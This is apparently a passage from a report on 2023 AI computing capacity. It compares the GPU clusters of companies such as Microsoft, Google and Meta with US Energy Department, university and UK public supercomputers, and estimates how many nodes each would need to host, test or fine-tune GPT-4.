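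The result shows that the chips could work as one cluster. In June, the record for the test was just under eleven minutes on 3,584 H100s. Azure used three times as many chips and was 2.7 times as fast, so it lost only about a tenth of the possible gain to communication and other overheads. Nvidia ran the test on 10,752 of its own H100s and finished 2% sooner, so renting the servers through a cloud slowed the work very little.

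Eagle, a Microsoft Azure system, entered the Top500 list the same month, and TOP500's *Highlights* (2023) ranks it third in the world. Azure's technology chief, Mark Russinovich, said that it had 14,400 H100s, as Data Center Dynamics reported. The official entry gives no GPU count, but that figure matches its total of 2,073,600 cores. Each server has two 48-core processors and eight H100s, and the list also counts the 132 small processors inside each H100 as cores, which makes 1,152 per server. The total therefore corresponds to exactly 1,800 servers, or 14,400 H100s.

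Eagle's benchmark run lasted about 32 minutes. Russinovich said the chips were "just a fraction" of the machine's eventual size, and that Microsoft was building it to train OpenAI's next models. SemiAnalysis describes a cluster in Arizona whose first H100 building was complete in 2023, but neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has said whether this was Eagle. The runs on 14,400 and 10,752 chips took place within a short time of each other in Microsoft's cloud and may well have used many of the same chips, so adding the two figures could count those chips twice.

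Microsoft never updated Eagle's entry. TOP500's *Microsoft Azure* shows the system in seventh place in November 2026 with its original score. Companies enter the TOP500 voluntarily, so it is a poor guide to what they own. The last large A100 system Azure had entered, in 2021, ran on 2,112 GPUs, around a tenth of the reported size of the GPT-4 cluster.

Microsoft also rented this kind of machine to others. From March 2023 it advertised H100 servers in groups of eight to several thousand GPUs, Data Center Dynamics reported. The advertised GPUs weren't necessarily available on any given day.

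### Google

Google designs its own accelerators and owns its data centres, so it could describe its hardware without a partner's permission. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) reports that one TPU v4 machine, usually called a pod, has 4,096 chips in 64 racks, and that Google had used the design since 2020. Each chip has 32 GB of memory, less than half as much as the larger A100. If GPT-4's reported weights filled the same share of memory on both chips, they would need about 128 TPU v4s, or two of a pod's 64 racks, instead of 56 A100s.

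Google has also run MLPerf on all 4,096 chips in a pod, so the pod's size is a measured figure as well. A pod is only part of Google's fleet, and Jouppi and colleagues give no total for the fleet.

Google trained PaLM, its 540-billion-parameter language model of 2022, on 6,144 of these chips, using three quarters of each of two pods. Jouppi and colleagues explain why a job that uses all 4,096 chips in a pod is hard to run. A pod has 1,024 ordinary servers, each controlling four TPUs. If each server works 99% of the time, about ten are down at any moment. A training job can't continue with chips missing, so it needs spare racks to replace the broken ones.

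Google's optical switches made it easier to run large jobs when some racks weren't working. Tiny mirrors in the switches redirect the light travelling between racks, so the scheduler can connect working racks from anywhere in the pod as if they stood side by side. Without the switches, the servers would have to work 99.9% of the time for large jobs to run at a reasonable rate.

Most jobs used far less than a pod. On one day in November 2022, 29% of the groups of chips Google's users requested had fewer than 64 chips, and 8% had between 2,048 and 3,072. Over 30 days that autumn, large language models accounted for 31% of the training on TPU v4s, and recommendation models, which Google uses for advertising, search and YouTube, accounted for 24%. Google's chip counts therefore overstate what its AI researchers could use for one model.

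### Meta

Meta owned its main research machine, the Research SuperCluster. The company announced that it had finished the cluster, with 2,000 servers and 16,000 A100 GPUs (Meta, 2023). An earlier phase had 760 servers with 6,080 GPUs, and Meta added about 10,000 more GPUs while researchers were using the first ones.

The British government's compute review, published two months before Meta's announcement, listed the company as having 21,400 A100s, 5,400 more than Meta's own figure of 16,000. Microsoft had said in 2022 that it would provide Meta with a dedicated cluster of 5,400 A100s through Azure, so the review's figure is probably the sum of what Meta owned, or was about to own, and what it rented. State of AI Report's *Compute Index*, which tracks the GPU counts of companies and countries, now gives 16,000. The index assigns chips to their owner or operator and lists renters separately,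 which would explain why the other 5,400 are missing.

Like Google, Meta divided its machine among many projects. Its largest language model of early 2023, LLaMA 65B, trained on 2,048 GPUs for 21 days. That was an eighth of the GPUs in the finished cluster, and the run took about a million GPU-hours, roughly a fiftieth of what GPT-4 reportedly took. Other teams used the machine for translation, speech and automated mathematics, and Meta introduced a system of changing priorities to reduce competition between them. Its previous research cluster was shared even more widely. According to Nvidia, it had 22,000 V100s and handled 35,000 training jobs a day. In 2020 Meta thus had more than twice as many V100s as the machine Microsoft announced for OpenAI, but OpenAI could use its chips to train one model.

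### Inflection AI and Anthropic

Inflection AI, the start-up behind the chatbot Pi, announced a much larger cluster than it already had. On 29 June 2023, Inflection AI (2023) said that it "is building" the world's largest AI cluster, with 22,000 H100s, together with Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave. Two days earlier, Inflection AI's *Announcing our collaboration with NVIDIA and CoreWeave on MLPerf* (2023) had put the existing cluster at over 3,500 GPUs. Nvidia says the benchmark used exactly 3,584, on a machine that Inflection helped develop and CoreWeave operated. That machine set the June record that Azure later beat.

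Inflection had 3,584 H100s running when it announced its plan for the cluster, about a sixth of the planned total. It expected to expand the cluster greatly within months, but 3,584 is the right figure for comparing public and private machines in mid-2023. That was 64 times the minimum number of H100s needed to host GPT-4.

Anthropic published no chip count for the clusters that trained its Claude models. It rented its machines, mainly from Google at first, and in September 2023 it named Amazon as its primary cloud provider. Its estimate of 100,000 GPUs was for the US public sector, not its own clusters. Press reports about its fundraising suggested that the next Claude model might cost a billion dollars to train. Converting that figure into a number of GPUs would require knowing the hourly price of a GPU, the length of the training run and how much of the money was for other things.

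Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had promised the British government access to models, but an official in 2023 could not have looked up the total computing capacity of any of the three. OpenAI's main cluster is known only from leaks, and Google published the size of a pod but not the number of pods.

### Dedicated use

A chip count doesn't show how long one job can keep the chips. In a dedicated cluster, one organisation controls the whole machine and uses it for one purpose, so a training run can continue for months without making way for other users. OpenAI had this arrangement at Microsoft, which described its clusters as "designed and dedicated" to training OpenAI's models.

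Interruptions waste a lot of time in training. At certain points all the GPUs exchange results in a step called allreduce, and none can continue until the exchange finishes, so one broken server can hold up thousands of others. Engineers regularly save the model's state so they can restart from the last saved copy after a failure. According to the leak, an "absurd number of failures" was part of the reason for GPT-4's low utilisation. A run that also had to stop for other people's jobs would lose even more time.

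Google and Meta each controlled their own machines, but teams within each company competed for them, as university researchers do on a public supercomputer. Unlike on a public supercomputer, a manager could prioritize one model and give it thousands of chips for weeks. Meta said in 2023 that some of its largest projects could now train for that long without interruption.

The companies used other GPUs to answer customers. Microsoft had spread its inference GPUs across a cloud with more than 60 regions, because customers are scattered around the world and a reply doesn't need thousands of chips. Patel and Wong wrote that inference cost several times as much as training. A developer could most easily have tested its own model on these inference GPUs. If OpenAI really served GPT-4 from clusters of 128 GPUs, it could have taken one cluster away from customers for a day and run 20 million tokens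 of test questions on it, without using its training cluster.

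## What the US government and US universities had

The largest public machines in the United States belonged to the Department of Energy. The department maintains the country's nuclear weapons and pays for much of its physics research, and it has bought supercomputers for both. Its Office of Science funds three computing centres for unclassified work: the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) in Tennessee, the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF) near Chicago, and the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) in Berkeley, California. In 2023 these centres had about 75,000 accelerators in service. For comparison, hosting GPT-4 would have taken about 56 Nvidia A100 accelerators. Argonne had another 64,000 accelerators in a machine it was still testing.

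### Frontier and Summit

Frontier, at Oak Ridge, led the Top500 list throughout 2023 and opened to its full range of users that spring. *Frontier System Architecture* (Glenski, 2023) describes 9,408 nodes, each with four AMD MI250X accelerators of 128 GB. The 37,632 accelerators have about 4,800 TB of memory in total, more than twice the highest estimate of the memory in the cluster that trained GPT-4.

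Counts of Frontier's GPUs can differ by a factor of two because each MI250X consists of two chips, with 64 GB of memory each, that the machine's software treats as separate GPUs. A node therefore has four MI250Xs but eight GPUs by the software's count, and the whole machine has 37,632 MI250Xs or 75,264 GPUs. These totals are for 9,408 nodes. OLCF's *Frontier User Guide* now gives 9,856 nodes in 77 cabinets, but Frontier had 74 cabinets in February 2023, so the lower node count is the right one for that year.

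Oak Ridge also still ran Summit, Frontier's predecessor from 2018. OLCF's *Summit System Overview* (2019) lists 27,648 V100s in 4,608 nodes. So in 2020 this one US government machine had nearly three times as many V100s as OpenAI had for training GPT-3.

Summit's weakness by 2023 was its GPU memory. Each node has six V100 GPUs with 16 GB of memory each, or 96 GB in total. According to *Crusher Tips & Tricks* (Papatheodore, 2022), the GPUs in Crusher, a small test system for Frontier, have four times as much memory as Summit's and read it almost twice as fast, at 1.6 TB per second instead of 0.9. A large model therefore has to be spread over many more nodes on Summit than on Crusher.

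OLCF's *Summit FAQs* describe Summit as "dedicated to open science", and Frontier has the same mission. Open science generally means research that scientists intend to publish. In 2023 OLCF supported 1,676 users on 598 projects, in fields from climate to nuclear physics. Most large projects got their time through INCITE, an annual competition that HPCwire's *INCITE Program Awards Supercomputing Time to 75 High-Impact Projects* calls the primary means of fulfilling the open-science mission. A safety test of a company's secret model, using questions the tester also wants to keep secret, fits awkwardly with that mission even if the hardware is suitable.

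### Perlmutter and Polaris

In 2023, Perlmutter, at NERSC, had 7,168 A100s with 328 TB of GPU memory. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on the same chip. Perlmutter's original 1,536 GPU nodes have four 40-GB A100s each. NERSC added 256 more nodes on 21 December 2022 (*Perlmutter Timeline*), with four 80-GB A100s each (*Perlmutter Architecture*). A later NERSC presentation (2025) gives the same total number of GPUs. The often-cited figure of about 6,000 GPUs includes only the original nodes.

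The older count has persisted partly because NERSC kept publishing it. A diagram in NERSC's *2023 Annual Report* (2023) still shows 1,536 GPU nodes and labels Perlmutter a "pre-production system", although according to the report's text it was fully operational in July 2023.

NERSC opened Perlmutter to all its users in May 2022 and began deducting the time they used from their projects' allocations that October. Its engineers were still repairing the network in the first half of 2023. They replaced cables and a faulty switch in February, and in late May they updated the switches' firmware to stop large jobs from failing. On 15 March they turned off a feature that speeds up data exchange between GPUs on different nodes, because it was making nodes crash, and they turned it back on five days later. OpenAI had released GPT-4 on 14 March. Anyone who had obtained its weights and tried to run it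 on Perlmutter that week would have found the machine much slower than its specifications suggest.

Perlmutter was nearly 95% busy from June to December. NERSC had about 10,000 users that year, of whom 60% worked at universities, 28% at the Energy Department's laboratories and 4% in industry. Some of their jobs used as much computing as a test of a frontier model. For example, researchers from Berkeley and Nvidia used an AI weather model to produce more than 7,000 variations of a global forecast. The job used 256 GPUs for three days, or about 18,000 GPU-hours. A question-and-answer test of GPT-4 would have used 200 to 1,000 GPU-hours, and a modern agent test with a billion tokens would have used 10,000 to 50,000.

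Argonne's main GPU machine was Polaris, which went into production in August 2022, according to ALCF. ALCF's *Polaris Machine Overview* lists 560 nodes with four 40-GB A100s each, or 2,240 GPUs in all. Polaris ran machine-learning and simulation projects, and teams used it to prepare their programs for Aurora, a much larger machine. Polaris had about 90 TB of GPU memory in total, around a quarter of Perlmutter's.

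Argonne also had a few smaller systems that might have been easier for a tester to access. ALCF's *2023 Science Report* (2023) lists 24 nodes with eight A100s each, an extension of an older machine called Theta. Their combined GPU memory was 8.32 TB, which matches 22 nodes with 40-GB chips and two with 80-GB chips, and was enough to hold GPT-4's weights twice. The centre's AI Testbed had hardware from five other AI chip makers, including Cerebras and Groq, in groups of at most 72 accelerators. The Testbed would have been a poor choice for a first test, because someone would have had to adapt the model to unfamiliar hardware and then check that its answers hadn't changed.

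### Aurora, installed but not open

Aurora had more accelerators than any single cluster a company had announced by the end of 2023. ALCF's *Aurora Machine Overview* lists 63,744 Intel GPUs in 10,624 nodes. Each node has six GPUs and 768 GB of GPU memory, so the whole machine has over 8,000 TB. Five nodes together have enough GPU memory to hold GPT-4's weights.

Argonne, Intel and HPE finished installing Aurora's hardware on 22 June 2023, according to Intel. The machine was still far from ready for general use. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne installs final components of Aurora supercomputer* explains that selected science teams would next move their programs onto it, partly to find faults. The laboratory had yet to do acceptance testing, which checks that the machine works as the contract requires. ALCF's *Aurora's First Year* gives January 2025 as the date Aurora opened to researchers,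 a year and a half after installation finished.

Rick Stevens, who led computing research at Argonne, said in Intel's announcement that the laboratory would train large open-source generative models for science on Aurora before accepting the machine. Argonne could therefore have tried to run someone else's language model on it in late 2023, but the tester would have had trouble telling whether a strange answer came from the model or from a hardware fault.

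Sunspot, a smaller copy of Aurora, was in better condition. Argonne had deployed this test system in late 2022 with two racks of Aurora's hardware. At Aurora's 64 nodes per rack, it had 768 GPUs with about 98 TB of memory, slightly more GPU memory than Polaris had. But it was meant for preparing programs for Aurora, and any test would have interrupted that work.

### Fitting GPT-4 on Frontier and Perlmutter

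GPT-4's weights reportedly take up 3.6 TB. Holding them in GPU memory would take eight Frontier nodes with 512 GB each, because seven would be 16 GB short. On Perlmutter, it would take 23 of the nodes with four 40-GB A100s or 12 of the nodes with four 80-GB A100s.

These counts depend slightly on the definition of a gigabyte. Chip makers often mean 2^30 bytes, properly called a gibibyte (GiB), which is about 7% more than a billion bytes. OLCF's *Frontier's Architecture* gives 512 GiB per node, which means seven nodes can hold the weights after all. If Perlmutter's memory is also counted in GiB, the weights fit on 21 nodes instead of 23, with almost no space to spare.

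Eight Frontier nodes would probably be enough to run GPT-4 in practice. A tester would want spare memory and would avoid splitting a layer of the model between nodes, which slows it down badly. GPT-4 reportedly has 120 layers, so each one takes up about 30 GB. Putting 15 layers on each node would fill 450 GB of its 512 GB and leave nearly 8 GB free on each of its eight GPUs for the prompts, intermediate results and software.

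Perlmutter would need at least 24 nodes to hold the model, rather than 23, because a node with 160 GB of memory can hold at most five whole layers. That would leave only 2.5 GB free on each GPU. With four layers per node, the model would need 30 nodes and leave 10 GB free per GPU. Thirty nodes have 120 A100s, close to the 128 on which OpenAI reportedly served GPT-4.

By the lower estimate of 1 trillion parameters, GPT-4's weights take up 2 TB and fit on four Frontier nodes or 13 of Perlmutter's smaller nodes. Even by the larger estimate, they fit on eight Frontier nodes, less than a thousandth of the machine, or 30 Perlmutter nodes, less than 2% of its GPU nodes.

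Eight Frontier nodes look fast enough to run the model at a reasonable speed, as well as large enough to hold it. Each of their 64 GPUs would hold about 56 GB of weights, which it can read in 35 milliseconds, compared with 32 for the A100s on the 56-chip machine described earlier. Frontier is weaker at moving results between GPUs in the same node. Glenski gives 200 GB/s between the two halves of an MI250X but only 50 GB/s in each direction over a link between separate MI250Xs. Any two A100s in a Perlmutter node can exchange 100 GB/s in each direction. A model with its layers split over all eight GPUs in a Frontier node would have to use the slow links for every token.

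Frontier would probably have taken longer than the A100s' 4 to 18 hours to run the 20-million-token test, but a delay of a day or two wouldn't have made the test impractical. The estimate assumes the software worked well on AMD's chips, which a tester in 2023 couldn't take for granted.

Frontier and Perlmutter could also have handled the heavier work of fully fine-tuning GPT-4. This needs 25 to 29 TB of memory, which means 50 to 57 Frontier nodes or 158 to 180 of Perlmutter's smaller-memory nodes. Polaris could have done it with about a third of its nodes.

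### The weapons laboratories

The Energy Department's weapons laboratories are Lawrence Livermore in California, Los Alamos in New Mexico and Sandia, which has sites in both states. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, and these laboratories use simulations to judge whether the ageing stockpile still works. The department keeps the largest computers for these simulations on classified networks.

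Sierra, at Livermore, was the main GPU machine for classified work on the nuclear stockpile in 2023. Its design was closely related to Summit's, and its 17,280 V100s had enough memory to hold GPT-4's weights many times over. Only people with the right security clearance and a reason to work on the stockpile could use it. An AI safety researcher at another agency or a university could apply for time at Oak Ridge, but not on Sierra.

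Livermore began installing Sierra's successor, El Capitan, in July 2023 but did not finish it that year. The machine uses AMD's MI300A, which combines a CPU and a GPU in one package and has 128 GB of memory. El Capitan topped the Top500 list in November 2024. Los Alamos had a smaller machine, Venado, on order in 2023, and OpenAI installed one of its models on it in 2025.

The laboratories also had unclassified machines. LLNL's *Production GPU Clusters* lists Lassen, a smaller version of Sierra with 3,168 V100s, in Livermore's collaboration zone (CZ), a network open to approved outside partners. Another cluster, RZAnsel, has 216 V100s in a more restricted zone. Lassen was larger than any university's machine. A joint project with Livermore was probably the most realistic way for an outsider to use a weapons laboratory's GPUs.

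### Academic machines

The National Science Foundation, which funds much of American university research, pays universities to run supercomputers for researchers elsewhere. Since September 2022, researchers have applied for time on most of these machines through a single system called ACCESS. The machines were much smaller than the Energy Department's.

Delta, at the University of Illinois, was one of the National Science Foundation's best supercomputers for AI. Most of its A100s were in 100 nodes with four 40-GB chips each. It also had 400 A40s, a cheaper GPU with 48 GB of memory and slower links. Bridges-2, in Pittsburgh, had 24 nodes with eight 32-GB V100s each, and some older nodes with less memory. Frontera, at the University of Texas, was the foundation's most powerful supercomputer and had its own application process outside ACCESS. Almost all of its computing power came from CPUs.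 Its GPU section had 360 Quadro RTX 5000s, which Nvidia designed for workstations.

Universities also bought machines for their own staff and students. In 2020, Nvidia's *Amped Up* predicted that Indiana University's Big Red 200, with 256 A100s, would become the fastest university-owned supercomputer in the country. The University of Florida soon passed it with a 1,120-A100 section of its HiPerGator cluster, bought largely with gifts from Nvidia and one of the company's founders. Each chip has 80 GB of memory, so the section has the same total GPU memory as Polaris. Few universities had anything comparable, and a more typical one had between a few dozen and a few hundred GPUs of several generations. Individual research groups had often paid for these GPUs and had priority in using them.

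The table shows how many nodes GPT-4's weights would have filled on each machine. Prompts and other working data need about a quarter more.

| Machine | Accelerators | Memory each | Nodes to hold 3.6 TB | Share of those nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 37,632 MI250Xs | 128 GB | 8 | 0.1% |
| Summit | 27,648 V100s | 16 GB | 38 | 0.8% |
| Perlmutter, smaller-memory nodes | 6,144 A100s | 40 GB | 23 | 1.5% |
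| Perlmutter, larger-memory nodes | 1,024 A100s | 80 GB | 12 | 5% |
| Polaris | 2,240 A100s | 40 GB | 23 | 4% |
| Lassen | 3,168 V100s | 16 GB | 57 | 7% |
| HiPerGator, A100 nodes | 1,120 A100s | 80 GB | 6 | 4% |
| Delta, four-A100 nodes | 400 A100s | 40 GB | 23 | 23% |
| Big Red 200 | 256 A100s | 40 GB | 23 | 36% |
| Bridges-2, 32-GB nodes | 192 V100s | 32 GB | 15 | 63% |
| Frontera, GPU nodes | 360 RTX 5000s | 16 GB | 57 | 63% |

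GPT-4's weights fit on both Frontier and the main A100 section of Delta, although Frontier has 94 times as many accelerators. The machines in the bottom two rows are nearly useless for this purpose in practice, because a tester would have had to take over most of a national machine's GPU nodes, and Frontera's cards would have had to pass results through a chain of more than 57 nodes for every token. Delta and Big Red 200 are more plausible. Either could have run the question-and-answer test in a few days at most if its managers had set aside a quarter to a half of its A100s for that long.

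The drop in scale is much clearer for full fine-tuning, which needs at least 25 TB of memory. Of the academic machines in the table, only HiPerGator has that much on one kind of chip. A university team on Delta could still have used a method that needs less memory, such as LoRA.

### NIST and other possible testers

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency most likely to test frontier models for the US government, owned none of these machines. NIST is part of the Department of Commerce and develops measurement methods and technical standards. It published a framework for managing the risks of AI in January 2023. On 1 November, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced that NIST would house a US AI Safety Institute.

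NIST's scientists have used in-house clusters for work such as modelling materials. It is uncertain how many accelerators these clusters had in 2023, or how much memory, so any claim about whether NIST could have hosted GPT-4 on its own premises would be a guess. Hosting it would not have required a large machine. Nvidia launched its server with eight 40-GB A100s in 2020 at a price of $199,000. Fourteen of these servers have as much GPU memory as the 56 larger A100s in the earlier estimate and would have cost about $2.8 million at that price, excluding the network, storage and staff. NIST's budget for 2023 was roughly $1.6 billion, though Congress had committed most of it to other things, and buyers in 2023 often waited months for GPUs.

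NIST could also have asked to use another agency's machine. ALCF accepts researchers from government agencies, universities and companies, and about 5% of NERSC's users in 2023 came from government laboratories outside the Energy Department. Government researchers had to compete with other users for time.

The Energy Department was in a better position because it owned the machines and employed the people who ran them. In his executive order on AI of 30 October 2023, President Biden gave the department 270 days, until the summer of 2024, to plan tools and testbeds for evaluating AI models, with particular attention to nuclear, biological and chemical threats.

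## What the UK had

British researchers had fewer than 1,000 A100s to share in March 2023, according to the UK government's compute review, while the American machine Perlmutter alone had 7,168. The 984 British A100s listed in a footnote to the review were split among Tursa, a physics machine in Edinburgh (456), Cambridge's CSD3 (320), and Baskerville at the University of Birmingham (208).

These numbers match the machines' specifications. Tursa has 114 nodes with four 40-GB A100s each, according to *DiRAC*, by EPCC, the Edinburgh centre that houses it. The University of Cambridge's *High performance computing* describes 80 servers with four 80-GB A100s each. Wong's *How to use Baskerville Portal* (2023) lists 52 Baskerville nodes with four A100s each, which are 40-GB chips in all but six nodes and 80-GB chips in those six.

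The figure of 984 is a little low as a national total. It leaves out Sulis, a machine with 90 A100s for researchers in engineering and the physical sciences. The University of Warwick's *New Tier 2 HPC platform launched by HPC Midlands+* announced Sulis in November 2021, and including it brings the total to 1,074. Swansea University has another 48 A100s, but it is unclear whether they were in service by March 2023, and only partner institutions in Wales and their collaborators can use them, according to SHAREing's *AccelerateAI*. The count also leaves out the clusters that about 42 universities and colleges pay for themselves.

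However, 984 is too high a count of the chips available to AI researchers. Nearly half were in Tursa, whose main users are theoretical physicists. Only some of CSD3's GPUs were open to applicants nationwide. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which pays for many of these machines, listed 62 A100s at CSD3 in its national call (EPSRC (2024)), although CSD3 had 360 by then.

The UK's public stock of GPUs grew modestly during 2023. Cambridge added 40 A100s in July, and DiRAC, the physics service that manages Tursa, planned to add 256 A100s with 80 GB of memory each that year. The big increase came later from Isambard-AI, with 5,448 Nvidia chips, and Dawn, with 1,024 Intel GPUs, according to the UK Government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*.

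### ARCHER2

Officials sort Britain's public machines into tiers. Tier 1 machines serve the whole country, Tier 2 machines are regional, and Tier 3 machines belong to single universities. ARCHER2, in Edinburgh, was the most powerful Tier 1 machine in 2023 and had about 4,000 users. When the full system opened in November 2021, it ranked 22nd in the world and fifth among machines based on CPUs (ARCHER2 (2021)). A year later it ranked 28th, and Frontier was 56 times as powerful.

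ARCHER2 has 5,860 nodes with two 64-core CPUs each. In 2023 it had no accelerators, and it was almost no help with large language models because CPUs do the arithmetic and read the weights so slowly. It did have plenty of memory, about 1,770 TB according to its hardware guide, and GPT-4's weights would have fitted on 14 nodes.

EPCC gives the theoretical speed of ARCHER2, the national supercomputer, as 28 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 64-bit precision, or 4.8 × 10^12 per node. The CPUs are twice as fast at 32-bit precision but no faster at 16-bit than at 32-bit, so it takes about 33 nodes to match the 16-bit speed of one A100. The whole machine's theoretical 16-bit speed is therefore equal to that of about 180 A100s.

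ARCHER2's slow memory would also make a model like GPT-4 slow to run. GPT-4 reportedly uses 280 billion parameters to produce one token for one user, so it has to read 560 GB of weights. An ARCHER2 node reads about 0.4 TB per second at best, and the nodes have to work in sequence because each layer needs the result of the one before. A token would therefore take about 1.4 seconds, and a 500-token answer more than 11 minutes. On nodes with eight 80-GB A100s, reading the weights for the same answer would take about 18 seconds.

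A tester could have run a long list of short questions by loading hundreds of copies of the model and sending each one a few. But programs such as vLLM ran on GPUs, so someone would have had to adapt or write software for ARCHER2, and the job would have taken up much of the national machine. ARCHER2 was far too slow for training. Even at its full theoretical 32-bit speed, it would have needed twelve years to do the arithmetic that GPT-4's training reportedly took.

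ARCHER2's staff knew about the shift to GPUs. *Emerging technologies* (2023), a report from the University of Edinburgh and the manufacturer HPE, notes that almost all the top American machines had GPUs and ARCHER2 had none. HPE had given the support team access to AMD GPUs to try out in 2022. ARCHER2's users got 16 AMD GPUs in early 2024, in a system that ARCHER2's *AMD GPU Development Platform* describes as too small for production research.

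### The GPU machines

Tursa is part of DiRAC, which provides computing for theorists in particle physics, astrophysics, cosmology and nuclear physics. DiRAC is also a Tier 1 service, but it has several machines at different universities. One in Durham has 360 TB of ordinary memory for simulating the universe on a large scale, according to a presentation for N8 CIR, a research computing group of northern English universities.

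Physicists use Tursa to calculate how quarks and gluons make up particles such as protons. They divide space into a grid and spread the grid over many GPUs, which constantly exchange results with their neighbours, so Tursa has a 200-gigabit network card for every GPU. A language model too large for one node also needs a fast network, and DiRAC's *Extreme Scaling Service (Edinburgh)* describes Tursa as very well matched to training such models. However, a committee awards most of Tursa's computing time to physicists.

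Tursa was large enough for serious AI research by academic standards. French researchers trained BLOOM, an open model about the size of GPT-3, on 384 A100s over four months. Tursa had 456 A100s, so a British team could in theory have trained a similar model if the physicists who used Tursa had given up more than four fifths of it for that long.

CSD3 and Baskerville are Tier 2 machines with a much wider range of users. CSD3 is mostly a CPU machine, and its GPU section is called Wilkes3. Baskerville's partners include the Alan Turing Institute and the Rosalind Franklin Institute, which studies biological imaging. The Franklin's biologists needed GPUs because older CPU machines couldn't handle the data from their instruments efficiently, according to the institute's *Baskerville High Performance Computing*.

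JADE was the only Tier 2 machine designed for machine learning, according to its user guide. The University of Oxford bought the 2020 version for £5 million and called it the largest AI-focused supercomputer in the UK. It had 504 GPUs in 63 nodes, but they were older V100s, so the review counted them separately. Most AI research in 2020 used models that fit on one or a few GPUs, and JADE's managers organised the machine accordingly. According to JADE's *The Slurm Scheduler*, one group of nodes runs jobs on single GPUs and another runs jobs that use all eight GPUs in a node, for up to 24 hours.

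GPT-3 takes up 350 GB at 16 bits. A normal job on JADE, the one regional machine for machine learning, could use eight V100s, which have at most 256 GB of memory in total, so it couldn't run a model of GPT-3's size without compressing it. JADE stayed in use until November 2024, when its operators withdrew access to its nodes (University of Sheffield, *JADE II (Tier 2 GPU cluster)*).

### Fitting GPT-4 on British machines

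Cambridge's Wilkes3 was best suited to testing GPT-4. Each of its four-GPU nodes can hold nine of the model's reported 120 layers, with 12.5 GB left free on each GPU, so the whole model fits on 14 nodes, or 56 A100s. This equals the minimum estimated earlier.

Such a job would even have fitted within the normal rules. According to the University of Cambridge's *Ampere GPU Nodes*, users at the higher service levels can have up to 64 GPUs for up to 36 hours per job. A test of 20 million tokens takes 4 to 18 hours on 56 GPUs, so someone with GPT-4's weights, working software and enough hours in their allocation could have submitted it through the normal queue. The lowest service level allows 32 GPUs for 12 hours. That many GPUs can hold GPT-4 at 8 bits, though the test might have needed more than one job. The university calls these limits provisional, and they may have been different in 2023.

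An agent test with a billion tokens would have taken between 5 and 25 jobs of 36 hours on the 56 GPUs. That could mean more than a month of computing, plus time in the queue between jobs.

The table shows what GPT-4 would have needed on each GPU machine as it was in March 2023, assuming that JADE's V100s have 32 GB. The figures leave roughly 10 GB or more free on each GPU for prompts and other working data.

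| Machine | Accelerators | Total GPU memory | GPUs to run GPT-4 | Share of the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tursa | 456 A100s | 18.2 TB | 120 | 26% |
| CSD3 (Wilkes3) | 320 A100s | 25.6 TB | 56 | 18% |
| Baskerville | 208 A100s | 9.3 TB | 92 | 44% |
| JADE | 504 V100s | 16.1 TB | 160 | 32% |
| Sulis | 90 A100s | 3.6 TB | Does not fit | – |

Sulis has exactly as much GPU memory as GPT-4's weights reportedly take up, which leaves no room to process a prompt. Even compressed to 8 bits, the weights wouldn't have fit in a single job, because Sulis' *Resource Limits* allows only 30 GPUs per job, with 1.2 TB between them. Sulis also lacks the fast links that the other machines have between GPUs in the same node. Sulis' *GPU jobs* warns that its GPUs are unlikely to suit training models that are spread over several GPUs. Sulis' designers wanted a machine that could run thousands of small simulations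 side by side, which depends little on those links.

OpenAI reportedly served GPT-4 on clusters of 128 GPUs. Copying one would have taken 13% of the national stock of 984 A100s, and twice as many GPUs as Cambridge allows one user.

Full fine-tuning would have been much harder. It needs 315 to 360 A100s, about a third of the 984, but that estimate is for 80-GB chips and most of Britain's had 40 GB. The job needs 25 to 29 TB of memory, about half of what the three machines had in total. The machines couldn't have shared the work, because GPUs in Edinburgh, Cambridge and Birmingham can't exchange results fast enough to train one model.

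Wilkes3 had 25.6 TB of memory, enough for full fine-tuning only by the lowest estimate and with almost no room for intermediate results. The extra GPUs in July brought it to 28.8 TB, which matches the highest estimate but leaves nothing spare. Tursa's planned upgrade would have given it enough memory, at 38.7 TB. If GPT-4 has 1 trillion parameters instead of 1.8 trillion, full fine-tuning needs only 14 to 16 TB, and either machine could have held it in March. LoRA would still have fitted on 56 of Wilkes3's GPUs.

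### Machines that researchers couldn't freely use

The government's own large machines would have added little. The Met Office's supercomputer in 2023 was a Cray XC40, completed in 2016. It was three separate machines with a combined speed of 14 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and like ARCHER2 it used CPUs. Its replacement, a ten-year project costing up to £1.2 billion, was also for weather and climate work. AWE's machines simulate the use and storage of nuclear warheads, and the government's review gives no figures for their size.

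Nvidia's Cambridge-1 was far more suitable. The company launched it in 2021 with 640 A100s, eight in each of 80 servers. No British public machine had as many. If they were 80-GB chips, fewer than a tenth of them would have been enough to run GPT-4. Nvidia had spent $100 million on the machine and reserved it for healthcare and the life sciences.

Researchers at University College London and King's College London were training models on brain scans to help doctors spot signs of disease. No public machine could support the work, so they bought clusters with dozens of accelerators and relied on free access to Nvidia's Cambridge-1. A government that wanted to test GPT-4 on Cambridge-1 would have had to ask Nvidia for an exception, because the machine was intended for medical use.

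### Foreign machines

British researchers could get much more computing power abroad by applying for time on two supercomputers that the European Union had funded through its EuroHPC programme. These were LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy, which ranked third and fourth in the world in November 2022. Leonardo had about 14,000 A100s, roughly 14 times the British total. LUMI had the same AMD accelerators as Frontier, and the same number per node (four), so about eight of its nodes would have been enough for GPT-4. One British researcher told the review that EU machines had provided six times as many GPU-hours as were available in the UK.

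This access was temporary. Many of the existing EU systems were expected to close by 2027, according to the review, and British researchers had no direct right to use their successors, including Jupiter, the EU's first exascale machine.

British researchers could also apply for time on American machines, including Frontier, through the INCITE competition, but a British minister couldn't simply order a test on Frontier. UK researchers had taken part in 5% of INCITE projects since 2010, and a UK-based scientist led most of those. One project, led by University College London, used deep learning to speed up the search for new drugs.

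The quantum chemistry project by Imperial College London and DeepMind was granted 850,000 GPU-hours on JUWELS Booster, a German machine, after the companies involved could not offer time on their own systems. According to the review, the work would have been impossible in the UK. The same amount of time would keep all 984 of Britain's A100s busy for 36 days, and neither Baskerville nor Wilkes3 had opened when the researchers introduced their method in 2020. The question-and-answer test of GPT-4 needs at most about 1,000 GPU-hours, so the grant would have covered it 850 times.

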